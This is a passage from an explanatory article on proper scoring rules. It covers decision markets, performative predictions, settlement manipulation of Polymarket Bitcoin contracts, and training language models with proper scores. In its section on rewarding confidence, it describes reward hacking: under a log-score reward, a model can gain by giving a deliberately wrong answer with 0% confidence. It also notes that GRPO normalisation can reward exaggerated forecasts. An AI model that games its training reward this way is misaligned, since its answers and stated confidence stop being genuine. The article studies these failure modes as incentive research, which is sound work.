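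This solution fails in a decision market, where many people forecast the results of each option and the client picks the option with the best forecast. In a common design, each trader changes the current forecast and earns the difference between her score and the score of the forecast she replaced. Suppose the market's forecast for X is 60%, which is correct, and its forecast for Y is 50%, but one trader knows that Y has a 10% chance. If she corrects the forecast for Y, the network airs X and she earns nothing. If she also pushes the forecast for X down to 5%, the network airs Y and she expects to earn (0.5 − 0.1)² = 0.16. The bonus for success doesn't deter her, because it is part of both scores and cancels out. Othman and Sandholm showed that no decision market can make honesty optimal if the client always takes the option with the highest forecast.

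In Chen and Kash's solution, the client gives every option some chance of being chosen. Suppose the network promises to air the show with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other show 10% of the time. It then divides the expert's Brier loss by the probability with which it chose the show that aired. The show with the lower forecast airs a tenth of the time, but its loss is multiplied by ten when it does. The expert's expected total is therefore 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33 if she is honest, whichever show the network favours. She can't lower it by steering the choice, and a misreport about either show raises it by the usual squared error. Chen and Kash work out the proper scores for every decision rule of this kind, including decisions with more than two possible outcomes.

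To keep the expert honest, the network must sometimes air a show it expects to fail. With a 90–10 split, the chance of success falls from 60% to 55%. With a 99–1 split, it falls only to 59.5%, but the expert's loss on the less promising show is multiplied by 100. If Y airs and succeeds, her forecast of 10% gives her a loss of 81 units instead of 0.81. Chen and Kash also give a rule without such large multipliers, in which the network chooses each show with a probability proportional to its forecast. Y would then air one time in seven, and the chance of success would be about 53%. All these rules require the client to go through with the worse option when the random draw selects it, which a hospital choosing between treatments could hardly do.

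### Paying with shares

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study a client who can't make such a promise and always follows the expert's recommendation. If he wants that recommendation to be honest, he can also strictly reward her for revealing the recommended action's expected utility (the average value to him of its possible results) and her forecast of any evidence he will see before acting. He can't strictly reward her for revealing anything else about the result, such as how uncertain it is or how likely a disaster is.

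Suppose one project will certainly earn $50,000, while another is equally likely to earn nothing or $100,000. A client who cares only about average profit values them equally. If he pays an expert for a detailed forecast of the result, she may expect to earn more from the first project because it is easier to predict. She would then recommend it even if it earned only $49,900. To avoid this, the client has to pay her the same expected amount for both projects, so he cannot also reward her for forecasting the details. Under the Brier score, she would even prefer an action certain to end badly over a better one with several equally likely results.

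Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every suitable payment amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the client's project. If the expert holds any positive number of shares, she wants the client to take the best action. If he also wants to learn that action's expected value, he can sell her shares at rising prices. She will keep buying until the next share costs more than she expects it to pay, so the number she buys reveals her estimate.

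Othman and Sandholm's score works this way. An expert who reports *r* in effect buys 2*r* shares for a total price of *r*², and each share pays 1 if the show succeeds. With only two outcomes, the expected utility is the probability of success, so the client learns everything he wants to know about the chosen option. With more outcomes, he may learn that a project has a good average result without learning how likely it is to ruin him.

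If the client consults several experts, he must not let any of them sell shares they don't own, because an expert who profits from the project's failure has a reason to recommend a bad action.

### Forecasts that change the event

A forecast can change an event even if no single client acts on it. For example, a forecast of high inflation may lead people to buy goods early and so push prices up (Chan, 2022, *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*). This is a performative prediction, because publishing it changes the probability of the event it predicts.

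Suppose that reporting a probability *r* of high inflation changes the actual probability *P* to 0.3 + 0.5*r*. A report of 60% then makes the probability exactly 60%. This fixed point is the only report that is accurate once its own effect is counted, but another report has a better expected score.

| Report *r* | Resulting probability *P* | Loss from uncertainty, *P*(1 − *P*) | Loss from inaccuracy, (*r* − *P*)² | Expected Brier loss |
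|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 30% | 45% | 0.2475 | 0.0225 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The proof that the Brier score is proper assumed that the forecaster couldn't change the loss from uncertainty. Here she can reduce that loss by making high inflation more likely and so easier to predict. Her total expected loss is 0.3 − 0.1*r*, so raising her report always improves her expected score. Her best report is 100%, which is 20 points too high and makes high inflation more likely than an accurate forecast would.

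*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that no strictly proper score avoids this problem. For any such score and any fixed point strictly between 0% and 100%, the event's probability can depend on the forecast in a way that makes some other report better. This is true even if the dependence is weak enough that there is only one fixed point. The paper also shows that if the dependence is a smooth function drawn at random, under mild conditions, the best report is almost never a fixed point, unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0% or 100%. Near a fixed point, a small misreport barely reduces accuracy, but it usually makes the event a little easier or harder to predict, so moving the report slightly in one of the two directions raises the expected score.

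The size of the misreport depends on the forecaster's influence, meaning how much *P* rises for each unit increase in *r*, and on the convex curve *G* that defines the score. If her best report lies strictly between 0% and 100%, the slope of her expected score must be zero there, which gives

*r* − *P* = influence × *G*′(*r*)/*G*″(*r*).

For the Brier score, the right-hand side is influence × (*r* − ½). If the influence were 0.2 instead of 0.5, with the same fixed point of 60%, her best report would be about 63% and the resulting probability about 61%, so weak influence does limited harm in this case. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes and forecasters who maximised their Brier score. The distance between the reported and resulting probabilities (the square root of the summed squared gaps) averaged 0.10.

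Accuracy may not be enough if there are several fixed points. In another of their examples, a newspaper publishes the chance of a bank run, and its readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. Forecasts of 10% and 90% are both accurate and have the same expected Brier loss, 0.09, so the score gives the forecaster no reason to prefer the one that probably saves the bank. With the example's response function, the report that minimizes her expected loss is 100%, which makes a bank run about 95% likely and has an expected loss of 0.054.

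### Can a special score restore honesty?

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for events with two outcomes, a client who knows an upper limit on the forecaster's influence can choose a score that makes the best report as close to accurate as he likes. By the formula above, the ratio *G*′/*G*″ has to be small everywhere, and for the exponential curve *e*^(*Kr*) it is always 1/*K*. With *K* = 50 and an influence of 0.5, the misreport is 0.5/50, or one percentage point. In the inflation example, the forecaster would report 62% and the resulting probability would be 61%.

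But under this score, the penalty for the same small misreport varies enormously with the true probability. It is about 4,000 times as large at two thirds as at one half. A misreport that costs $1 at 25% costs about $72 billion at 75%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under every score with this kind of guarantee, the penalties vary exponentially, even if we ignore probabilities near 0% and 100%. They warn that an AI model trained on such a score might predict well near two thirds and badly near one half.

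The exponential score also favours some fixed points over others. If the curve rises with the probability of a bank run, the forecaster would choose the fixed point near 90%. The client could reverse the curve to favour 10%, but only if he knew in advance which outcome he preferred.

With three or more outcomes, no proper score can guarantee a nearly accurate report. When the forecaster's influence is small, the error a client must allow for grows at least in proportion to it. With two outcomes, *G* is a curve over a line and can bend sharply, relative to its slope, at every point. With three, *G* is a surface over a triangle, and to guarantee a nearly accurate report it would have to bend sharply along its contour lines too. Every contour would then be a tiny loop or a short arc across a corner, and such contours can't fill the triangle.

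### Removing the gain from influence

Since changing the score does so little, other proposals try to stop the forecaster from gaining from her influence. Chan adds an audit that is more likely to catch larger misreports. Suppose its expected penalty in the inflation example is *m*(*r* − 0.6)². The forecaster's best report is then 0.6 + 0.05/*m*, capped at 100%. With *m* = 0.5 she reports 70%, and with *m* = 5 she reports 61%. A heavier penalty brings her closer to 60%, but she never reaches it. Chan proves the same for every strictly proper score in two models of influence, unless the true probability is 0%, 50% or 100%.

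A flat salary combined with the audit does make honesty optimal. The forecaster's pay no longer depends on the event, so she gains nothing by changing it, and she avoids the penalty by reporting honestly. But the auditor must be able to recognise a misreport, which may require knowing the true probability. A flat salary also gives the forecaster no reason to learn more about inflation.

Another difficulty is that Chan defines an honest forecast as the probability the event would have had without the forecaster's influence. In his second model, near-certain forecasts make an event less certain, for example because supporters of a sure winner stay home on election day. If a candidate's initial chance is 80% and the forecaster reports 80%, the chance falls to about 69%. She passes the audit because her forecast matches the initial chance, even though it is wrong once people have read it.

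Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that the forecaster should instead choose the best report for the probability produced by her previous report, ignoring how the new report will change that probability. Starting from 30% in the inflation example, she would report 45%, then 52.5%, then 56.25%, and so on towards 60%. This could suit an AI model, because its developers control how it is trained. A human expert paid by the Brier score would still notice that reporting 100% earns more. Oesterheld and colleagues also show that a prediction market ends up near a fixed point if each trader has little weight in it, because no trader then gains much by moving the forecast.

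Another approach is to ask for forecasts that don't depend on how people react. In a simplified version of the Covid-19 example from Boeken and colleagues, the government imposes social distancing if the forecast chance of an outbreak is above 50%, and distancing always prevents the outbreak. Then no forecast can be accurate, because a high one prevents the outbreak and a low one allows it. The forecaster can instead say that an outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it, which is true whatever the government does.

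Boeken and colleagues prove that such conditional forecasts are guaranteed to have a correct answer only if the forecast affects the event solely through the conditions it names. If people also stay at home because they read the forecast, conditioning on government policy doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Even when the condition is met, ordinary proper scores fail for the same reason as in the television example. The forecaster can steer the government towards whichever policy has the more predictable result.

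They propose two ways to score conditional forecasts. One pays the forecaster according to the client's utility and adds a proper score, which must be suitably scaled because a reward for predictability can change the choice between two nearly equal policies. The other uses an unbiased estimate of the gap between the forecast and the probabilities it produces, so the forecaster gains nothing by making the event more predictable. Suppose a forecast *r* gives each of two independent events the same probability *P*, and let *a* and *b* be their outcomes, each 1 or 0. The product (*r* − *a*)(*r* − *b*) then has an expected value of (*r* − *P*)², which in the inflation example is lowest at 60%. This second method is hard to apply because most important events happen only once.

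Rubi Hudson, one of Oesterheld's co-authors, proposed in 2025 to score predictors against each other, so that each one's penalty is her own loss minus her rival's. Suppose two people forecast inflation and the public responds to the average of their reports. If the first says 60% and the second says 100%, the average is 80% and the probability of high inflation becomes 70%. The expected losses are 0.22 for the first and 0.30 for the second. Exaggerating reduced the expected loss of a forecaster working alone, but here it gives the second forecaster an expected penalty of 0.08. Making the event more predictable lowers both losses equally, so it doesn't change either penalty. In this example, 60% is the best report whatever the rival says.

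The same method can protect a client who has to choose. If one expert says that show X has only a 5% chance, her rival can truthfully say 60%. A network that follows the more favourable forecast will then air X, and the rival can expect to win by (0.6 − 0.05)², or about 0.30. This works if both experts know the same things. But if only one of them knows that Y has a 10% chance and the other believes 50%, the better-informed expert wants Y to air, because she expects to win by 0.16 if Y airs and by nothing if X does.

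### Tampering and inside information

Some forecasters can change the event directly. An employee who gives her company's new product a 10% chance of launching on time has a Brier loss of 0.81 if it launches on time and 0.01 if it is late. If she can delay the launch herself, she can say 0% and guarantee a perfect score. In a prediction market, people buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and treat the price as its probability. The temptation can be much greater there because she can bet as much as other traders will accept. Chen and Kash cite work by Shi, Conitzer and Guo, who designed scores that don't encourage harmful actions. Roughly, the difference in a participant's pay between the two outcomes has to stay below what tampering would cost her.

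An employee who has inside information that the launch will be late can bet on the delay without causing it. Her bets push the price towards the truth, so people who rely on the market get a better forecast, although the traders on the other side lose money and may stop taking part. If she causes the delay, the price may also be accurate, but the market has helped cause the delay it predicted. An accurate price therefore doesn't show whether someone tampered with the event.

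Tampering can take very little effort. In October 2025, people had bet on which words speakers would use in an earnings call by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. At the end of the call, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, read out several of those words, which changed who won.

### Five-minute bets on Bitcoin

The most detailed evidence of tampering comes from *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026). They studied a contract on the prediction market Polymarket that pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin is at least as high at the end of a five-minute period as at the start. The result depended on a single price at the close, which a service called Chainlink calculated from many exchanges. Someone holding the "up" contract could therefore buy Bitcoin in the last few seconds to try to lift the closing price to the starting price or above.

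Dai and colleagues compared trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, before and after the contract launched on 12 February 2026. After the launch, the imbalance between buying and selling in the last ten seconds of each period, relative to the rest of the period, was about 50% larger. In the roughly 6% of periods when the bet was still close to even, the increase was 3.9 times as large as in other periods.

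The price movements also suggest tampering. About a tenth of the movement from the late trades reversed within ten seconds, and about a quarter did in the close periods. There was no such reversal before the launch. If the late trades had reflected news about Bitcoin, the price should have stayed where they left it.

They then labelled a period "manipulated" if the trading imbalance in its last ten seconds was at least 16 times the typical imbalance earlier in the period. The label covered a tenth of all periods and didn't depend on who won. The table shows how often the less likely side won when the late trading favoured it, and how often it won in normal periods. The last two columns cover the time after Polymarket changed its settlement rule.

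| Market's chance for the favourite | Underdog wins, late push (Feb–Apr) | Underdog wins, normal periods (Feb–Apr) | Underdog wins, late push (Aug–Oct) | Underdog wins, normal periods (Aug–Oct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 65% | 41% | 24% | 46% |
| 60–70% | 68% | 29% | 16% | 33% |
| 70–80% | 54% | 18% | 23% | 24% |
| 80–90% | 54% | 9% | 12% | 13% |
| 90–100% | 34% | 1% | 2.5% | 2% |

Before the change, when a late push went against a favourite with at least a 90% chance of winning, the favourite lost about one time in three. These win rates don't prove intent, because sudden news could also cause heavy trading and change the result. The reversals and the concentration in close periods are better evidence of tampering. Dai and colleagues also consider whether sellers of the contracts were buying Bitcoin to hedge, but reject this explanation because sellers have almost nothing to hedge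 when one side is nearly certain to win, and would have bought gradually instead of in one burst at the end.

Polymarket's public records also show who made money. Dai and colleagues call an account a manipulator if it traded in at least five manipulated periods and made at least $2,000 in them. The 821 accounts that qualified, out of about 243,000, made $8.2 million in manipulated periods and roughly broke even in the rest. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the manipulated periods, and professional market makers lost $0.6 million. But because this method selects accounts by their profits, it would also pick out lucky traders, who would tend to break even in the other periods too. The records also don't show whether these accounts placed the orders on Binance. The $8.2 million is therefore an uncertain estimate of what manipulators earned.

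On 7 August 2026, a few weeks after the press reported the study's first version, Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price. Since 14 August, that average has covered the last 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds moves the settlement price by a sixth as much as before. The extra imbalance in those ten seconds fell to 13%, from 30% in the eleven weeks before the switch. It was no longer concentrated in close periods, and the price reversals disappeared. Late news also counts for less in an average, so some of the change in the table would have happened without manipulators, but this doesn't explain the fall in late trading as easily.

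Dai and colleagues also followed 921 accounts that met their definition of a manipulator in the eleven weeks before the switch. These accounts made $7.4 million in manipulated periods during those weeks and $8,000 in the eleven weeks after the switch. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the new rule's effect, because accounts chosen for their past profits would probably have done worse later anyway, and only 323 of them were still trading. Dai and colleagues found little sign that manipulators had started spreading their trades over the whole minute instead.

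A longer betting period also seems to help. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract had the same settlement rule as the original five-minute one, but the extra imbalance at its close was only about 7%, with no reversal. Over fifteen minutes, the price has more time to move well away from its starting point, so a push of the same size is less likely to change the result.

These remedies suit prices that keep moving and take money to shift. An organiser can't average a product launch or the words in an earnings call. Dai and colleagues also mention limiting the size of bets, which reduces what a tamperer can win. But if tampering costs almost nothing, as in the Coinbase call, even a small bet can make it worthwhile, and it is safest not to offer the question.

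## Do people and language models report honestly under proper scores?

A forecaster with no rivals, no outside interest and no influence over the event may still misreport under a proper score. The proof that honesty is best assumes she wants to maximize her expected score, but people may also dislike risk, misjudge chances or want their reward soon.

### Risk, distorted chances and impatience

Risk aversion pulls reports towards 50%. If the forecaster from the first section, whose utility was the square root of her payment, believes 80% and a client pays her $1 minus her Brier loss, her best report is about 74%. This lowers her average payment only from 84 cents to 83.6, but raises her payment in the worse outcome from 36 cents to 45. A forecaster who enjoys risk reports a probability further from 50% than she believes.

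*Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* (Carvalho, 2015) describes a remedy that Winkler suggested in 1969. The client chooses the payments so that the forecaster's utility, rather than the money, follows a proper score. In this example he squares each payment, so an honest report of 80% earns her 92 cents if the event happens and 13 cents if it doesn't. Her utility is then exactly one minus her Brier loss, so she again does best by reporting honestly. But the client has to know her utility function to do this.

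Even then, she may not weigh the payments by their probabilities. In experiments with gambles, people tend to act as if small chances were larger than they are, and moderate and large chances smaller. Tversky and Kahneman proposed a formula for the weight that a person gives to the better of two outcomes when its probability is *p*:

*W*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ).

The worse outcome gets the remaining weight, 1 − *W*(*p*). Setting γ = 1 gives no distortion, but if γ = 0.6, an 80% chance gets a weight of only 60%. Carvalho proves that such a forecaster reports these weights instead of her beliefs, so she reports 60% when she believes 80%, even if the client has fitted the payments to her utility.

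Carvalho suggests estimating how a person distorts probabilities from her reports on events with known probabilities, then using that estimate to correct her other reports. The correction would turn her report of 60% back into her belief of 80%. A report of 50% is harder to correct, because with γ = 0.6 she reports 50% whenever her belief is between about 34% and 66%. In that range, she gives whichever outcome pays more a weight below one half, so she does best by reporting 50%, which makes the two payments equal.

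Impatience distorts reports when one outcome brings the score sooner, as with the antitrust question on CSET-Foretell. Suppose a client asks whether a volcano will erupt in the next ten years, and the forecaster believes there is a 20% chance that it erupts this year and no chance after that. She gets her score at once if it erupts, and otherwise waits ten years. If she cares half as much about a score ten years away, she halves the weight on no eruption, so her odds of 20 to 80 become 20 to 40 and her best report is 33%. If the client had asked for the chance of no eruption, she would report 67% instead of 80%.

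Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, show that this kind of discounting gives forecasters a reason to misreport under every strictly proper score. They looked for the effect on Metaculus by comparing forecasts on 775 questions with a scheduled resolution date, such as those about elections, and 798 questions that could resolve yes early but could resolve no only at the end. They measured the gap between the two groups within each of 202 active forecasters, to avoid comparing different people, and weighted the forecasts to balance the topics.

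For events that happened 30% of the time, the average forecast was 32.9% if the answer had a scheduled date and 36.4% if the event could happen early. For events that happened 70% of the time, the averages were about 70% and 79%. Impatience would raise forecasts in this way when an event could happen early. It would lower them when an event could only be ruled out early, and forecasts on a smaller set of such questions were too low.

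This doesn't prove that forecasters were misreporting. Hoga and Lehmann acknowledge that a cognitive bias could produce the same gap, but think it unlikely because the error reverses when the question is reversed. The reversal rules out a general habit of giving high numbers, but forecasters could still honestly overestimate how soon things change, which would make their forecasts of change too high and their forecasts of no change too low.

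Impatience also can't fully explain a gap this large. Under Metaculus's log score, a forecaster would move her forecast from 70% to 79% only if she cared roughly 1.6 times as much about her score if the event happens as about her score if it doesn't. Half of the forecasts looked less than four months ahead, so she would have to be very impatient.

Hoga and Lehmann's preferred fix is to ask whether the event will happen by a certain date, and to give out all rewards on that date. This removes the incentive that formal scores create, but a forecaster who correctly predicts a war still gains her reputation on the day it starts.

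### Paying with a chance of a prize

A client can remove the effect of risk aversion, without knowing the forecaster's utility function, by rewarding her with a chance of winning a prize. Hossain and Okui proposed this in *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (2013). The client calculates the forecaster's loss and draws a random number. If her loss is below the number, the forecaster wins the prize. Otherwise, she gets a smaller prize or nothing.

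If the loss is the Brier score and the number is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a forecaster's chance of winning is one minus her loss. If she believes 80% and reports it, she wins with a probability of 96% if the event happens and 36% if it doesn't, so her overall chance is 84%. No other report gives her a better chance. Her attitude to risk doesn't matter, as in the lotteries for forecasting competitions. It also doesn't matter if she distorts the chances when she weighs them, as long as she prefers a higher overall chance of winning to a lower one.

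*Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) points out that the method still assumes a forecaster values the prize equally whether or not the event happens. A farmer might value an $8 prize twice as much in a drought. If she believes the chance of a drought is 50%, her best report is 67%, because this raises her chance of winning if there is a drought and lowers it if there isn't.

In early experiments, the binarised rule produced more accurate reports than paying people their Brier score in money, and many economists adopted it. But these experiments compared the two payment methods, and didn't show that people were reporting their actual beliefs.

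### An experiment with known probabilities

Researchers usually can't check whether a report matches a person's belief. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, made the comparison possible by telling people the probability and then asking for it. In each of ten rounds, a computer picked a red or a blue urn, and students at the University of Pittsburgh learned the chance that it had picked the red one, which was 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%. They then reported how likely the red urn was, under the binarised rule with a prize of $8.

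All participants learned that reporting their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning. About 60 of them also saw their chance of winning with each urn for every report they considered. In this group, 41.5% of reports differed from the stated probability, typically by a wide margin, and 85% of participants gave at least one such false report. Among another 60 who were told nothing about these chances, only 21.7% of reports were false.

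| What participants knew about their chances of winning | False reports, all rounds | False reports when the probability wasn't 50% | Reports moved towards 50% when the probability wasn't 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full details | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| Full details and a calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| No details | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |
| Feedback after each round (rounds 1–2) | 21.7% | 20.0% | 3.1% |
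| Feedback after each round (rounds 9–10) | 34.2% | 40.6% | 8.7% |

The details make hedging look attractive. If the true chance of the red urn is 80%, reporting 70% instead raises the chance of winning from 36% to 51% if the urn is blue, and lowers it from 96% to 91% if the urn is red. Because the red urn is four times as likely, the overall chance of winning falls from 84% to 83%, which costs 8 cents on average when the prize is $8. Several participants wrote afterwards that they had stayed at or near 50% because this guaranteed a 75% chance of winning whichever urn it was.

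Some participants may have had trouble combining the two chances. When the calculator did this for them, the pull towards 50% disappeared, but false reports remained common. Danz and colleagues estimate that trouble combining the chances explains about a quarter of the false reports when the probability wasn't 50%. They estimate that another 38% would have occurred even without any details about the payment, and that the remaining 37% came from something else about the payment. Risk aversion doesn't seem to explain the false reports, because participants who avoided risk in a separate test were no more likely to misreport.

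The feedback group started without details and saw only the chance of winning that each report had earned. They reported falsely more often as they learned how the payment worked. However, most of the increase was in reports that were too close to 0% or 100%, so a wish to hedge can't fully explain it.

Danz and colleagues also removed the forecasting task and asked people to choose directly from the list of paired chances. Most still didn't choose the pair with the highest overall chance of winning, which suggests that the payments themselves, rather than the wording of the question, lead people away from the honest report.

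These errors can change the conclusions of other research. Danz and colleagues reran a well-known study of why more men than women choose to compete in tournaments. When participants didn't see the details of the payment, men were more overconfident than women, and this helped explain why more men competed, as in the original study. When participants saw the details, their reports moved towards the middle and the gap in confidence disappeared.

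In *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa reanalysed the data and confirmed the pull towards the middle. This makes an error in the original analysis less likely, but it isn't new evidence, because the data came from the same participants.

Danz and colleagues cite earlier studies in which proper scores produced better reports than improper ones, and both worked better than no payment, so the experiment doesn't show that incentives are useless. But people who see exactly how a proper score pays may respond to something other than their overall chance of winning.

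A client could therefore tell people that honest reporting is in their interest and leave out the details. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls this the "intimidation method" and describes a study in which it led to more accurate reports than a proper score. Under the binarised rule, the statement is true for anyone who wants the best chance of winning. Under some other payment schemes it may be false, in which case the client would be deceiving people. Results from the feedback group also suggest that the method works less well once people learn from experience how they are paid. Honesty was also easy in the urn experiment, where nobody had any other reason to misreport.

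### Training a language model on a proper score

Developers also use proper scores to train language models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to the same question. The training procedure scores them and adjusts the model to make answers like the better-scoring ones more likely. Because the score affects the model through these adjustments, training with a proper rule can still produce a poor forecaster.

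In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained five versions of the model GPT-OSS-120B, each with a different strictly proper score. They used 7,076 questions about events in the news, such as whether a candidate would win an election, and gave the model only articles from before a cutoff date. They tested each version on 965 other questions. Two of the scores, Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8), belong to a family called beta scores. Beta(2,8) puts most of its weight on errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) on errors near 50%.

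| Score used in training | Brier score on the test | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.1861 | 0.110 |
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.095 |

All five versions beat the original model. A forecaster who always said 28.5%, the share of test events that happened, would have a Brier score of 0.204. The five versions differ more in calibration error, the average gap between forecasts and observed frequencies, than in Brier score. Calibration error is more than twice as large for Beta(8,8) as for the log score.

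Training with different proper scores can produce different forecasters because the scores differ in how much they penalize one wrong report relative to another. If an event happens, the log score of a 10% forecast is 0.69 better than that of a 5% forecast, but the log score of a 50% forecast is only 0.11 better than that of a 45% forecast. Under the Brier score, the differences are 0.093 and 0.053. Training with the log score therefore puts much more weight on correcting forecasts that were far too low than training with the Brier score does.

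Small differences in the table may be due to chance, because Turtel and colleagues trained most versions only once. When they trained the log and Brier versions three times each, the log version had the better average Brier score, 0.1651 against 0.1662, which reverses the order in the table. The log version also had a lower average calibration error, 0.043 against 0.066, but its worst run had a higher error than the Brier version's best run.

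The two scores differed more consistently in the kind of error they left in the forecasts. In all three runs, training with the Brier score made the forecasts more informative about what would happen, while training with the log score left less random variation in them, according to a statistical model that Turtel and colleagues fitted to the forecasts.

The study covers one model and one set of questions, and the training settings were not tuned for each score. The versions also used different amounts of computation, since their reasoning ranged from about 360 to 2,700 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer. The lead authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, a company in this field, and built the questions with the company's software.

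### How training can turn a score into a contest

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, can make a proper score improper. It subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Turtel and colleagues leave out the division because it changes the scale of the reward from group to group.

Suppose, for example, that an event has a 70% chance and the model produces two forecasts, 70% and 90%. After the division, the better forecast always gets +1 and the worse one −1, however close their scores were. The 90% forecast is better whenever the event happens, so it averages 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, while the correct forecast averages −0.4. Training therefore favours exaggeration, although the correct forecast would have the better average without the division. Larger groups don't reduce the score to a win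 or loss, but the weight of an error still depends on the other forecasts in the group.

### Rewarding an answer and its confidence

Developers often train models on questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A guess then costs nothing, and the model has no reason to show that it is unsure. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a study from MIT, asked the model to state its confidence *q* as well and used the reward

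1 − (1 − *q*)² if the answer is correct, and −*q*² if it is wrong.

This is the ordinary reward for a correct answer minus the Brier loss of the stated confidence. It is also Othman and Sandholm's score for an expert who recommends one of several options. An honest report again earns *p*² on average, where *p* is now the chance that the answer is correct, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

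Damani and colleagues tested the reward with Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model, on questions from HotpotQA. Each question requires facts from two paragraphs, and they removed one or both from two thirds of the questions so that the model should often be unsure. The table shows the results after training, on HotpotQA and on six other collections of questions that the model hadn't trained on.

| Reward in training | Correct answers, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Calibration error, other collections |
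|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier loss | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The combined reward cut the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 with almost no loss of accuracy. A model that was right 63% of the time and always stated 100% confidence would have an error of 0.37. On a set of mathematics problems, the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

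This gap is large partly because the model trained only on correctness was never trained to state its confidence. Damani and colleagues also trained a separate model to judge that model's answers, and it had an error of 0.07 on HotpotQA. The combined reward still did better, without needing a second model. But calibration carried over only partly to new kinds of questions, where the error was 0.21 and the stated confidence was typically far from how often the answers were correct.

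### When a wrong answer earns more

The combined reward wouldn't work with the log score in place of the Brier score, although both are strictly proper. The model would then receive 1 + ln *q* for a correct answer and ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. If it states its true chance of being correct, its expected reward is

*p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*).

An answer with a 50% chance of being correct has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. The model would get a higher reward, 0, by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong, such as "banana" when the question asks for a year, and stating a confidence of 0%.

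| Chance that the best answer is correct | Expected reward with Brier loss | Expected reward with log score | Reward for a surely wrong answer with 0% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.31 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.36 | −0.07 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0 |

When the best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being correct, the log score gives the model a higher expected reward for choosing an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting 0% confidence in it. That confidence is honest, but the log score rewards certainty so strongly that the model gains by choosing an answer it can be certain about.

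A larger reward for correct answers reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the reward is 5 instead of 1, the wrong answer scores higher on average only when the best answer's chance of being correct, *p*, is below about 1.8%. Some threshold remains for any finite reward, because the ratio of the log score's gain from certainty to *p* grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. Damani and colleagues prove that a large enough reward works for any bounded proper score. A developer could therefore keep the log score by restricting confidence to between 0.1% and 99.9%, which bounds the score, and setting the reward for a correct answer to at least 7.

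The exploit reportedly appeared in a toy task but not on HotpotQA. The calculation shows which answers earn the most reward, but training can reinforce only the answers the model tries. A model that starts out trying to answer questions may rarely produce a deliberately absurd answer with 0% confidence.

### Strategy or imperfect learning?

A forecaster misreports strategically if she believes one probability but states another because she expects a better result from it. A model can also forecast badly because training hasn't taught it what to say. Both problems produce poorly calibrated records, so calibration error alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

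For people, the urn experiment comes closest to separating deliberate misreporting from mistaken beliefs, because the participants knew the probability. Some deliberately misreported it, so they hadn't just failed to learn the odds. Each false report lowered their overall chance of winning, so they either preferred chances that depended less on the outcome or misunderstood which report was best. The Metaculus forecasters may have gained from misreporting if they were impatient, but nobody knows what they believed.

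For the language models, the evidence points to imperfect learning. Under any of Turtel and colleagues' five scores, a model that held a probability would maximise its expected score by stating it, so the differences between the versions must come from what they learned. In the MIT study, the overconfident model's training reward didn't depend on the confidence it stated, so it had nothing to gain from overstating it.

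Learning from single outcomes is also slow, even with a proper score. If a model forecasts 50% and 60% for a fair coin, the worse forecast gets the better score half the time. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, measured the effect of this noise with school mathematics problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. Levy trained one version of a small model on the answers themselves and another only on yes-or-no outcomes, drawn by treating each answer as a percentage chance. In one run, the second version did almost as well as the first, but in another, with different random draws, it ended up closer to a model trained only on the format of its answers.

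Levy got better results by training on Polymarket prices instead of outcomes. This removes the noise of single events, but it trains the model to match the market's prices even when they are wrong.

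## Can any evaluation be made proof against strategic forecasters?

Mechanism design is economists' general method for designing rules for people who have their own aims. The designer first writes down what the evaluator wants to learn, what the forecaster wants and can do, and what the evaluator can observe. Any guarantee holds only under those assumptions.

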